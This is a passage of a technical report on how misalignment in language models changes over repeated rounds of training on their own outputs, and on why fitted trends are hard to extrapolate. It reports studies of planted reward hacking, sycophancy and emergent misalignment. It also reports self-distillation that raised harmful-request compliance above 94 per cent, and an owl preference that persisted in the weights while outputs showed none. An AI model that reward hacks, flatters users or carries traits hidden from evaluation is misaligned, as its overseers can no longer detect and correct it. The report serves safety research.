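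The formula also treats each question as if it trained a separate model, but all questions change the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a question's own contribution explained less than 1 per cent of the change in its answers at practical batch sizes. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82 per cent of them. After 20 steps, the majority answer had become right on 13 of 66 hard test problems where it was wrong at the start, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training on other questions can therefore move a question back across its threshold.

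This rescue depends on the wrong votes being unrelated. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each update and the update from true labels, where 1 means the same direction and a negative value means a partly opposite one. Flipping up to 30 per cent of the labels at random left the similarity at about 1. Flipping 20 per cent by a shared rule, based on answer length, cut it to 0.29, and flipping 31 per cent that way cut it to −0.13. Many alignment faults probably resemble the shared rule more than the random flips. A model that flatters users does so across many topics, so its errors would reinforce one another. The simple voting formula may therefore describe such a fault better than it describes scattered mistakes in maths.

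### Self-training on the likeliest answers

The settings a team uses to sample training text can create a threshold even without a vote, so that a rare fault is removed while a common one grows. Many samplers keep the most likely continuations until their probabilities reach a set total, such as 80 per cent, and discard the rest. If a model has two harmless continuations with probabilities of 60 and 30 per cent and a harmful one with 10, the sampler keeps only the first two. The harmful continuation never appears in the training data, and the next model is less likely to produce it. If the harmful continuation instead has 30 per cent and the second harmless one has 10, the sampler keeps the harmful one, and its share of the data rises to 33 per cent.

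A modest improvement is weak evidence that a lineage is on the side of such a threshold where error shrinks. Suppose a team trains a model this way for ten rounds, in a single run, and tests 400 independent answers before and 400 after. Misaligned answers fall from 17.5 to 13.5 per cent, so the average multiplier on the misalignment rate is (13.5/17.5)^(1/10) = 0.974 per round. Sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.943 to 1.007, which includes 1, meaning no change. Process noise of only 5 per cent per round widens the interval to between 0.93 and 1.02. The average could also combine prompts on which the fault is disappearing with prompts on which it is becoming permanent.

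### Faults that respond differently to the same training

Whether self-training helps also depends on the fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven kinds of consistency training, which encourages a model to give similar outputs when the sampling method or the wording of a request changes. They applied it to 108 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each with one deliberately planted fault:

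- reward hacking, which means scoring well through loopholes
- emergent misalignment
- reliance on accidental cues, such as whether a restaurant review mentions ambiance
- sycophancy, in the form of confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

Five of the methods create new training examples from the model's own answers. The other two train the model directly to treat a neutral request and a biased version of it alike, by matching either its internal activity or its answers. The table gives the share of runs in which the fault became less common, and the average change in its rate, in percentage points, for the two direct methods (20 runs per fault for each method).

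| Planted fault | Runs in which it fell | Matching internal activity | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Accidental cues | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

To explain the different signs, Africa and Mani analyse methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, such as the model's confidence. They prove that selection increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are misaligned more often, and reduces it if they are misaligned less often. Suppose half of all answers are confident, and 40 per cent of those are misaligned, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The overall misalignment rate is then 30 per cent. The best of three answers is a confident one 87.5 per cent of the time, so selection raises the rate to 37.5 per cent, a multiplier of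 1.25. Swapping the 40 and 20 per cent rates gives 22.5 per cent after selection, a multiplier of 0.75.

The theory is sound, but most of the effect seems to have another cause. Misalignment varied little with the score, usually by less than 10 percentage points, and in a test on reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer worked about as well as choosing among several. Plain training on the model's own most likely answers also reduced reward hacking in 70 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in 80 per cent. It barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points), while one method that had the model revise its drafts raised it by 7.8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that retraining on self-written text weakens brittle faults, while selection and revision strengthen coherent ones. They also found that a small and a large model wrote similar text when sycophantic but very different text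 when reward hacking, which supports this conclusion.

One of Africa and Mani's observations suggests a threshold. Earlier work had found that the two direct methods *reduce* sycophancy, and they attribute the difference to the starting models. The earlier models usually answered neutral requests honestly, so matching those answers spread honesty. The new models were already sycophantic, so matching their answers spread sycophancy instead. Whether sycophancy rises or falls would then depend on its starting level. Consistent with this, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in base versions of Llama but hardly changed in versions that had already been instruction-trained. However, instruction training changes much else about a model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting level.

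Most of the comparison covers a single pass of training, so it shows the direction of the first step but not the rate over several rounds. Africa and Mani also dropped models in which the fault had not appeared. Keeping only high starting scores makes an apparent fall more likely, through regression to the mean. This could exaggerate the improvement in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it can't explain the rise in sycophancy.

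### Growth that reaches the top of the scale

A percentage cannot keep growing by a constant multiplier, because it cannot exceed 100. This limits what one can learn from the largest rise so far in a model that began safe, reported in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. In self-distillation, the same model serves as both "teacher" and "student". The teacher's prompt contains a request plus a short cue, such as the word "Excellent", while the student's prompt omits the cue. Training moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student then becomes the next teacher. The experiment used 20 harmful requests for training, all of which the starting models had refused.

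With "Excellent" as the cue, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 26 to 94 per cent in Phi-4 14B and from 31 to 97 per cent in Qwen3 14B. Compliance did not rise in two controls, one in which the original model remained the teacher throughout and one in which the models simply trained on that first teacher's 20 answers, so the increase came from repeatedly replacing the teacher. Scores for arithmetic and following instructions held steady, so tests of general ability would not have revealed the increase.

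Training for long enough made the answers degenerate, for example into endless repetitions of the cue. The study therefore excluded every epoch (one pass through the 20 requests) with more than 5 per cent degenerate answers. From the remaining epochs, it reported the one with the most misalignment on a held-out set of questions. The two results above come from epochs 4 and 6. When the student rather than the teacher wrote the training answers, the epochs selected for the same cue were 30 and 50.

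This procedure shows that the method can produce a model that is both coherent and unsafe. It does not give a rate, because the outcome determined when training stopped. If the odds of compliance in Qwen3 rose by a constant factor, that factor was 2.04 per epoch, and compliance went from 31 per cent to 48, 65, 79, 89, 94 and then 97. But a run that jumped to 96 per cent in two epochs and then levelled off would have produced the same two published numbers, 31 and 97 per cent. The unit of time is also ambiguous. The teacher changed after every request, so six epochs contain 120 changes of teacher, and the factor per change is 1.04.

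Picking the worst epoch also exaggerates growth. If compliance followed a random walk with steps of 2 points and no trend, the highest of 50 epochs would average about 10 points above the start. The held-out set guards against lucky measurements but not against real random changes in the model. This would be a serious objection to an increase of 10 or 15 points, but the rises of 68 and 66 points are far too large for it to explain, and plots of individual runs show compliance climbing over successive epochs.

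The ceiling also complicates comparisons between models. Among six sizes of Qwen3, larger models showed larger rises, up to 64 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. The smallest models were more compliant to begin with, so they had less room to rise, which may explain part of the pattern. Under continued preference training, some traits likewise grew until they reached an extreme. Studies can make a rate recoverable by publishing the score at every epoch up to a length fixed in advance, along with the share of answers that were coherent.

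### A small component that grows

In the first round of that experiment, adding the cue "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to a request left the original models as safe as before or made them refuse more often. But the word probabilities moved further from the original with each epoch, which the compliance score did not capture. The movement was mainly in the first few words of an answer, where a refusal usually begins.

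An alignment score often adds up several components, each with its own multiplier. Suppose one fault starts at 10 points and shrinks by 40 per cent a round, while another starts at half a point and grows by 20 per cent:

*eₜ = 10·0.6ᵗ + 0.5·1.2ᵗ*

| Round | Shrinking part | Growing part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 10.50 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 0.72 | 4.32 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.24 | 2.02 |
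| 6 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.96 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 1.79 | 2.07 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 3.10 | 3.16 |

The total falls for six rounds, then rises, and by round 17 it is above its starting value. A log slope fitted to rounds 0 to 5 gives a multiplier of 0.72 and predicts 0.3 points at round 10, a tenth of the true figure. A curve with a multiplier of 0.55 and a floor of 1.5 points also misses the later rise, though it passes within 0.1 points of all six scores. Even with perfect measurement, an analyst would probably report that the error was settling at a low, stable level.

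If the two parts start at *A* and *B*, with multipliers *a* below 1 and *c* above 1, the total turns upwards at about

*t = ln[A·|ln a| / (B·ln c)] / ln(c/a)*

This gives 5.8 rounds here. Because *B* appears inside a logarithm, making the growing part much smaller does little to delay the turn. If that part started at 0.05 points instead of 0.5, no practical test would detect it, but the turn would come only 3.3 rounds later.

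In majority-vote training, a long improvement can be followed by a reversal. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on its own majority answers. When trained on about 17,000 competition problems, the model at first improved on other tests as fast as one trained on the true answers, but its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end it wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Identical answers always agree, so this fully met the training objective. Agreement and correctness had improved together at first, and the accuracy score gave no sign that they would diverge.

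The components can also all shrink at different rates. A planted liking for owls, for instance, fades slowly in some chains. The total then falls quickly until the fast-shrinking components are gone and slowly afterwards, so an analyst who fits only the early rounds will expect the fault to disappear sooner than it does.

### Ten generations of drift in writing style

Measuring the direction of change as well as its size can reveal components that a single score hides. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, followed eight small open models that trained on one another's text. In each generation, every model continued openings taken from human writing. Liu and Han then trained a fresh copy of each model on a pool of 2,100 of these texts. In the one run that lasted ten generations, all eight models contributed equally to the pool.

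Liu and Han represented each model's writing by an average embedding and measured how far it had moved from its starting point. They also scored how similar the direction of that movement was to its direction at generation 5, with 1 meaning identical. The table includes a prediction calculated for this report, in which every aspect of the writing approaches its final state with a constant multiplier of 0.6.

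| Generation | Drift | Predicted drift | Direction compared with generation 5 | Function words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 | 15.7 | 0.755 | 154 |
| 2 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 0.907 | 115 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 60.2 | 0.974 | 95 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 0.996 | 83 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 83.4 | 1 | 78 |
| 6 | 90.4 | 89.1 | 0.998 | 77 |
| 8 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 0.993 | 75 |
| 10 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 0.986 | 74 |

The drift appears to accelerate, growing more in the second generation than in the first, because cosine distance is half the square of the straight-line distance. The predicted drift is therefore 98·(1 − 0.6ᵗ)², which also starts slowly. Judged by size alone, a single constant multiplier fits the drift well.

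If every aspect of the writing changed at the same rate, each model would move in a straight line, and the cosine between its direction at any generation and its later path would be 1. After one generation the cosine was 0.755, an angle of about 41 degrees. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because two runs with different seeds were only 0.23 units apart at that point, compared with a drift of about 15. Some changes therefore happened early and others later. The slight turn after generation 5 is less certain, because the cosine between the two runs' directions was only 0.993 at that generation.

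An early trend can be badly misleading. The count of common function words, such as "the" and "of", fell from 211 per thousand words to 154 and then 115, about 26 per cent a generation. At that rate, it would have been 46 at generation 5 and 10 at generation 10. The actual counts were 78 and 74, and the count was almost flat after generation 5.

These are changes in style, not misalignment, and they come from one long run. They also depended on the sampling settings, which penalised repeated words. In a variant without the penalties, the function-word count started at 302 and rose. Whether the eight models appeared to draw together depended on the text encoder. The distance between them fell from 101 to 21 in five generations with one encoder and stayed roughly flat with another.

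### Testing for a threshold or a hidden component

The most informative way to find a threshold is to start models at several levels of error instead of following one lineage for longer. In the voting example, models that start at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 per cent would move to 10.4, 28.2, 50, 71.8 and 89.6 after one round. On a plot of new error against old, the threshold is where the results cross from below the line of no change to above it. These five rounds of training show that error shrinks from starting points below 50 per cent and grows from those above it, while five rounds on one lineage that starts at 49 per cent would show only a fall of 6.5 points and leave the behaviour above 50 untested.

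A team can produce the different levels by varying the share of faulty examples in the first training set. It should run several seeds from each starting model near a suspected threshold, because outcomes that split into two groups are evidence of a threshold.

An existing lineage can provide the data for a similar plot of each round's multiplier against its starting error. Measurement noise distorts this plot through regression to the mean, because the same score appears on both axes. Large errors then seem to shrink and small ones to grow, as they would around a stable level. A threshold produces the opposite pattern, so the noise can mask a real one. Testing each model twice solves the problem if one score is used for the horizontal axis and the other for the multiplier.

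Comparing two models that reached the same score by different routes can reveal hidden components. In the two-part example above, the error is 2.3 points at both round 4 and round 8, but it falls to 2.0 at round 5 and rises to 2.7 at round 9. If the score captured everything that matters, we would expect the same change after both rounds. A team can run this test by comparing a late model from its lineage with a fresh starting model trained to the same score. If the two then change differently, and the difference repeats over several seeds, the score leaves something out. This could also affect the experiment with several starting levels, because a newly planted fault may not behave like an old one of equal size.

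Scoring each fault separately takes less effort than either experiment. If a model had both reward hacking and sycophancy, and both responded as they did in Africa and Mani's runs that matched internal activity, the average of the two rates would fall by 18 points even though sycophancy rose by 19. Breaking results down by prompt as well would reveal the false floor that comes from averaging questions on opposite sides of a threshold. More categories mean fewer answers in each and more false alarms, so a team should choose the main ones before it sees the results.

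### Why early warnings are unreliable

In theory, a process shows warning signs before it loses stability. As the multiplier for small disturbances, *a*, approaches 1, each disturbance takes longer to fade, so successive scores become more alike while the scores as a whole vary more widely. The long-run variance of the error, *σ*²/(1 − *a*²), rises from 1.3*σ*² at *a* = 0.5 to 5.3*σ*² at *a* = 0.9.

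A few generations are not enough to detect that. Even if the scores are independent, the variance of one set of five scores must be at least 6.4 times that of the previous set before an analyst can conclude at the 5 per cent level that variance has risen. The similarity of neighbouring scores is no easier to use, because short series understate it.

The warning also applies only when a stable state weakens gradually. In the voting example, the threshold stays at 50 per cent, and a lineage crosses it because it started close to it or had bad luck. A run of bad luck can look like the expected warning because it moves several scores in the same direction. An analyst who looks back only at lineages that failed will therefore find such patterns even where stability never changed. To learn how often the pattern is a false alarm, a team also has to look for it in lineages that did not fail.

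Other signals come too late. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the model's reward for agreeing with itself and its distance from the original model both jumped only at the moment of collapse. They suggest using a small validation set with known correct answers, so that training can stop when performance peaks. The equivalent for alignment is a set of human-checked questions kept out of training. It detects a reversal only after the score has begun to worsen, so the team also needs to keep the weights of every earlier generation.

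## When a fitted trend can be extrapolated

To decide whether to run fifty more generations, a team has to extend the fitted curve beyond the generations it has already run. Curves that almost coincide over ten generations can be far apart by the hundredth.

### A liking for owls, passed on through numbers

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a harmless planted trait, a liking for owls, for ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, each on 90 question-and-answer pairs whose answers all praised owls. Each copy then continued 30,000 random number sequences, and a filter kept only the outputs made up of digits, spaces and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining numbers and wrote numbers for the next generation, and the process repeated. The liking passed down all three lineages even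 though no model after the starting one trained on any text about owls, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

Vo and colleagues used two readouts. For the first, each model answered 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and a keyword screen counted the answers that mentioned an owl. A human checker agreed with the screen on all 340 sampled answers. The second was a probe of internal activity, whose direction was the average difference between the starting models and the original model. Each lineage's direction was computed from the other two starting models, so nothing peculiar to a lineage could inflate its own score.

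| Readout | Starting models | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention an owl | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| The same, without the system prompt | 80% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Probe, as a share of the starting model's score | 1 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.58 |

The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers, so 21.1 per cent is well above its ordinary level. The probe fell much less, to an average of 0.575. (That is for a late layer of the network; an early layer gave 0.47.)

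The middle row concerns the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Every model wrote its numbers and trained under Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed it at generation ten, none of 180 answers mentioned an owl, but the probe stayed positive on every question, at 26 to 29 per cent of the starting models' scores. They then added the difference in activity between a generation-ten model and the original model to the original's activity as it answered. Without the system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers. The same procedure with a control lineage that never had the trait produced no mentions of owls. An analyst who saw only the zero count at generation ten would conclude that the trait had disappeared, although the weights still held a change that could produce it.

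The three lineages are not a random sample, because two of them came from seeds chosen for the high share of their number outputs that passed the filter. Vo and colleagues trained eight starting models that differed only in their seed. All eight mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of outputs that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. The worst starting model left only 444 usable examples. When Vo and colleagues cut a successful lineage's data to 444 examples, owl mentions in the first generation dropped from 36.7 to 3.9 per cent on an earlier set of questions. The amount of surviving data therefore had a large effect on whether the trait reached the next model, and that amount could not be predicted from how often the starting model mentioned owls.

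### Leaving out the first step

The largest fall came between the starting models and generation 1. This was also the only step in which the kind of training data changed, from text about owls to numbers, so it doesn't belong in a fit to the later rounds. An analyst who applied that step's multiplier, 0.556, to every generation would predict owl mentions of 0.3 per cent by generation ten, about a seventieth of the true figure. Without the first step, the average multiplier is 0.898. Most experiments with planted faults need the same precaution, because researchers train the starting model on examples of the fault and later models on their predecessors' outputs.

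The rate of decline varies even among the later steps. The probe score kept 95.5 per cent of its value per generation from generation 1 to 5, and 98.5 per cent from 5 to 10. For owl mentions, the figures were 86 and 93 per cent. In one lineage, a log slope gave a multiplier of 0.930, which predicts a fall from 58.3 to 30.4 per cent by generation 10. The observed rate was 18.3 per cent, and the endpoints alone give a multiplier of 0.879. Over twenty more generations, this small difference would compound, reducing 18.3 per cent to 4.3 per cent at 0.930 and to 1.4 per cent at 0.879.

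### Curves that agree over ten generations

Vo and colleagues found that a power law describes the probe scores closely. The score at generation *k* is proportional to

*k^−0.11*

Each doubling of the number of generations then lowers the score by about 7 per cent. The multiplier rises towards 1, from 0.93 between generations 1 and 2 to 0.99 between generations 10 and 11, but the score never stops falling.

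They fitted this curve to generations 1 to 7 and used it to predict the next three. The table adds two rival curves calculated for this report. For simplicity, these were fitted to the power law's values for generations 1 to 7 instead of the measured scores.

| Curve | Generation 8 | Generation 9 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.587 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Power law | 0.589 | 0.582 | 0.575 |
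| Constant multiplier (0.967) | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.530 |
| Shrinkage to a floor (0.585) | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.590 |

The power law clearly does best. The constant multiplier falls too fast. The third curve levels off too early, and by generation 9 the observed score is below the curve's predicted floor.

The power law outperformed two alternatives over three generations, but that isn't enough to justify extrapolating it to generation 100. The next table compares it with three other curves, also calculated for this report. All four are within 0.006 of the observed scores at generations 8, 9 and 10.

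| Curve | Generation 30 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Constant multiplier of 0.985 from generation 5 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Sum of two parts, with multipliers of 0.57 and 0.988 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.50, with the distance to it shrinking by 9% a generation from generation 5 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The settings of the three added curves were chosen using all ten generations, which gives those curves an advantage, and only the power law has passed a test on later data. But there is little reason in the scores to reject the other three. The four forecasts are fairly close at generation 30, but by generation 100 the highest is more than three times the lowest, and one curve has stopped falling.

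The two-part curve deserves particular attention because averaging declines that each have a constant rate can produce a power law. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of the human sense of balance, fitted a power function and an exponential to each person's data and found that the typical error was 31 per cent larger for the power function. When it fitted a single curve to all 921 measurements, the difference was negligible. The probe score averages over questions and lineages, so its slowing decline could come from a mixture of fast and slow parts that each shrink at a constant rate. Fitting each lineage separately, and each question if the data allow, would help check this.

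Owl mentions are too noisy to settle the shape of the trend. Vo and colleagues compared two curves by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores better. A constant multiplier scored −64.2 and a curve with a floor of 23 per cent scored −68.0. The floor's advantage disappears under the standard correction for small samples, which adds another 4 points for the extra parameter when there are only ten observations. At generation 20, the constant multiplier would predict 9 per cent and the curve with a floor would predict 23 per cent. Vo and colleagues treat the floor as a hypothesis because, they say, ten generations cannot distinguish slow decay to zero from a positive floor.

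For over a century, psychologists have had the same trouble choosing a function to describe human forgetting. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting in 1880, and *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* compares his results with three later data sets. The average AIC was −22.0 for a power function and −23.5 for a sum of two exponentials, so decades of replication have not clearly shown which fits better.

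A measure that detects a trait only above some threshold can also follow a different curve from the trait itself. Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, note that people recall a memory only if it is strong enough. If many memories are just above that level, a small loss of strength removes many of them from the score at once. In their experiment, 99 people recalled 95.8 per cent of selected word pairs after two other items, 91.3 per cent after 20 and 65.8 per cent after 80, so forgetting sped up. The keyword screen may work similarly, since it counts a preference only when the preference is strong enough to decide the answer. Between generations 1 and 10, owl mentions fell by 62 per cent and the probe reading by about 23 per cent, but both could reflect the same underlying decline.

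### Testing forecasts on later rounds

Choosing among curves by how well they fit all the data favours flexible ones. A common remedy is to leave out one observation at a time and predict it from the rest, but Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, warn that this is too optimistic for forecasting, because scores from later rounds help to predict earlier ones. They recommend leaving out the future instead:

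1. Fit each curve to the first few rounds, for example the first five.
2. Predict the score a fixed number of rounds ahead, with a range.
3. Add one more round to the data, refit, and predict again.
4. Compare the curves by the probability that they gave to the scores that actually occurred.

Ten generations, with at least five used for each fit, allow five tests of a forecast one round ahead, three at three rounds, one at five rounds, and none at twenty. These tests also overlap, because one unlucky training run affects several of them.

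The power law's success is limited evidence that it will hold over a longer range, because going from generation 7 to generation 10 is about half a doubling, while going from 10 to 100 is more than three. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that a useful law predicts held-out runs at the scale where people will make decisions.

Developers face a similar problem with scaling laws, which predict a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones, usually with a formula that combines power laws with a floor. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed a set of scores for which two curves were both within 1 per cent of the best possible fit. When the curves were extended to 300 times the computing power of the largest run, their estimates of the computing power needed for the same performance differed by a factor of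 74.6. On four published data sets, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's choice differed by factors of 14 to 146. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose reporting the range of forecasts from all the near-best fits.

More data near the start does not necessarily help. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, drew separate samples of 128 small training runs and fitted a scaling law to each. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because their estimates of the floor varied greatly. Lourie and colleagues conclude that these estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to flatten. In a lineage, the team would have to see much of the flattening before it could trust a fitted floor, and by then it would need a forecast less.

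Forecasts of AI progress have the same weakness. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and finds that four growth curves fit the data equally well. Tasks that take a person 125 years would become possible for AI systems between mid-2031 and late 2033 under one curve, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 under another.

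### How the uncertainty grows

Suppose, for the moment, that the multiplier really is constant. A lineage has run for *T* rounds, process noise has standard deviation *σ* on the log scale, and measurement noise is negligible. The variance of the log forecast *H* rounds ahead is then

*σ²H²/T + σ²H*

The first term comes from error in the estimated multiplier, which compounds with every further round. The second comes from new process noise. The two are equal when *H = T*, so the first term is larger once a forecast extends more rounds ahead than the lineage has already run. If *K* independent lineages share one multiplier, the terms are equal at *H = KT* instead.

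The table gives the factor by which the true error could lie above or below the forecast, at 95 per cent confidence, after ten observed rounds with *σ* = 0.1.

| Rounds ahead | Factor |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 30 |

An error of 10 points with an estimated multiplier of 0.9 per round should fall to 1.2 points in 20 rounds, but the uncertainty range is 0.3 to 5.5 points, and a forecast for 50 rounds is almost useless.

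Long-range forecasts seem less sensitive to small fitting errors under a power law than under a constant multiplier. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), uncertainty from a power law's exponent grows only with the logarithm of the distance from the data. If the exponent in the owl experiment is wrong by 0.01, the forecast at generation 100 changes by 2.3 per cent relative to generation 10. The same error in the logarithm of a constant multiplier would change it by a factor of 2.5. However, the range is this narrow only if the power law is the right curve, and a standard confidence interval is calculated on that assumption.

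A team should therefore calculate a range for each curve that passes the held-out test, with new process noise included, and plan for the worst of these ranges. If it needs a single range, it can average the curves, giving more weight to those that predicted better. For the owl probe at generation 100, the four curves above give values from 0.15 to 0.50, even before accounting for errors in their parameters.

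### A checklist for extending a trend

No fixed number of rounds makes a trend safe to extend. Ten may be plenty for predicting the eleventh and far too few for predicting the fiftieth. Four conditions matter more:

- The recipe has stayed the same and will continue to do so. It includes the filter, the judge, the amount of surviving data and the rule for choosing new seeds. When Vo and colleagues gave training more adjustable weights, in two variants, owl mentions in generation 1 dropped from over half to 1.7 per cent and zero, partly because less data passed the filter. Even the hardware can matter. Liu and Han found that the same chain with a replayed seed differed by up to 0.07 in diversity after three generations when they ran it on another computing cluster.
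- There are enough rounds to fit the curves and still hold some out. A curve with a floor has three parameters, so it needs at least four scores before the fit can show any error. The held-out stretch should be about as long as the planned extension. To forecast five rounds ahead, a team would want at least nine generations after the first step, and more if the scores are noisy.
- Different readouts agree. They needn't fall at the same speed, but a trait that fades on one and persists on another needs an explanation before anyone extends either trend. The team should also vary the test conditions, such as the system prompt.
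- The predicted errors lie within the range already tested. A lineage that has fallen from 30 to 15 points provides no direct evidence about errors of 1 point or 60, where the multiplier may be different because of a threshold or a hidden component. Starting models with lower or higher errors can extend the range.

If a lineage fails one of these checks, the team can still run a single round, compare the result with the forecast, and refit. This is safe as long as the team keeps the old weights and tests the new model before deploying it. Two or three scores in a row on the same side of the forecast suggest that the curve is wrong, even if each score is within the forecast's range.

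### What theory adds

A theory could justify a long forecast if it explained why the error must follow a particular curve. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a result of this kind for models that score their own answers and train on the scores. They define a condition number, *κ*, by dividing 1 by the probability of the model's most likely answer and averaging over prompts. It equals 1 if the model is completely sure of every answer. After *T* rounds,

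*κ_T ≤ U + qᵀ(κ₀ − U)*

This has the same form as shrinkage to a floor, with *U* as the floor and *q* as the multiplier. With *n* training examples per round, *q* is roughly 1/(1 + √(*nc*)), where *c* is the lowest probability the model assigns to its most likely answer across all prompts and rounds. The influence of a poor starting model therefore fades exponentially.

The proof assumes that training can produce the ideal model for its objective, and that the favourite answer always keeps a minimum probability, *c*, and a minimum lead over the runner-up. Both minima must hold in every round up to *T*, including future rounds, so early rounds cannot confirm them. The rate can also be very slow for long answers. If each of 100 words in the favourite answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring the proof's unspecified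 constants, *q* is then about 0.66. For 200 words, *q* is 0.997, which gives a half-life of about 260 rounds.

The quantity that shrinks in this theory is also not alignment error. The reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability for an answer, with no outside judge, and Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim to match an external preference. The exact solution to their training objective raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + *β*, where *β* sets the strength of the update, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose there are two answers, *β* = 0.2, and a model gives the harmful answer 60 per cent of the time. That rises to 73 per cent after five rounds and 92 per cent after ten. If the model starts at 40 per cent, the harmful answer instead falls to 8 per cent after ten rounds. The condition number improves from 1.67 to 1.08 in both cases. The theorem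 can support a forecast that a model will become consistent, but a team still has to measure which answer it converges on.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, do include outside preferences. In their model, a developer selects among a model's outputs, the next model trains on the selection, and the public then chooses which of that model's outputs to keep for future training. Both parties favour outputs with a higher reward but sometimes pick a worse one. The long-run result depends on how far their favourites overlap:

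- If they have the same favourites, everything else disappears from the outputs.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If there is no overlap, the developer's favourites survive, and the public's choices decide which of them.

In each case the share of unwanted outputs eventually falls at least exponentially, but the theorem does not give the rate, and the rate can vary too much to justify assuming a constant multiplier. Suppose a single selector sees two outputs at a time and prefers a good one to a faulty one 73 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of outputs are faulty, one round multiplies that share by 0.91. As faults become rare, the multiplier approaches 0.54. A team that extrapolated from the first round would therefore be too pessimistic, even though the selector's preference stayed the same throughout.

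Selection doesn't change the relative proportions of outputs that both parties rate equally highly. If 30 per cent of these outputs have a bias that neither party notices, 30 per cent will still have it in the long run. Falahati and colleagues also prove that, when the two parties' favourites differ, no process of this type can at once preserve both sets of favourites, give both parties equal influence and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting model. A forecast therefore has to specify the starting model even if the recipe is known exactly.

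Their theory assumes fixed preferences and a new model that reproduces the selected data perfectly. They tested it on points in a plane and on the length of sentences written by GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The owl lineages show why the second assumption matters. The number filter checked only the format of an output, so it could not detect a liking for owls in the numbers it kept. Perfect copying would have preserved the liking unchanged, but it faded, presumably because each new model learned its predecessor's habits incompletely. Vo and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that when a model imitates a teacher with the same starting weights, a small enough training step cannot move it away from that teacher. The theorem is consistent with slow fading, but it does not determine whether the trait falls to zero or levels off above zero.

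### A more capable successor

All the owl models had the same 7 billion parameters and began from the same weights. In practice, developers want each generation to be more capable than the last, and that increase in capability may change the multiplier in ways that cannot be seen in a chain of models that start out equal.

The way traits pass from one model generation to the next may change or stop working. In the original experiments on subliminal learning, a trait passed from teacher to student through numbers only if the two shared a base model or already behaved alike. Switching to a new base model might therefore end the liking for owls at once. But according to later work that Vo and colleagues cite, ordinary text can carry a trait between different architectures, so a developer who trains successors on written answers cannot count on a new base model to stop it.

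The successor may also take over parts of the training recipe. If it grades answers for the next round, the evaluator changes along with the model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that an evaluator revised on outputs it helped select may strengthen its own blind spots, and that some effects of an update may appear only in later versions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that if the successor redesigns the training procedure, any guarantee for the old procedure has to be checked again.

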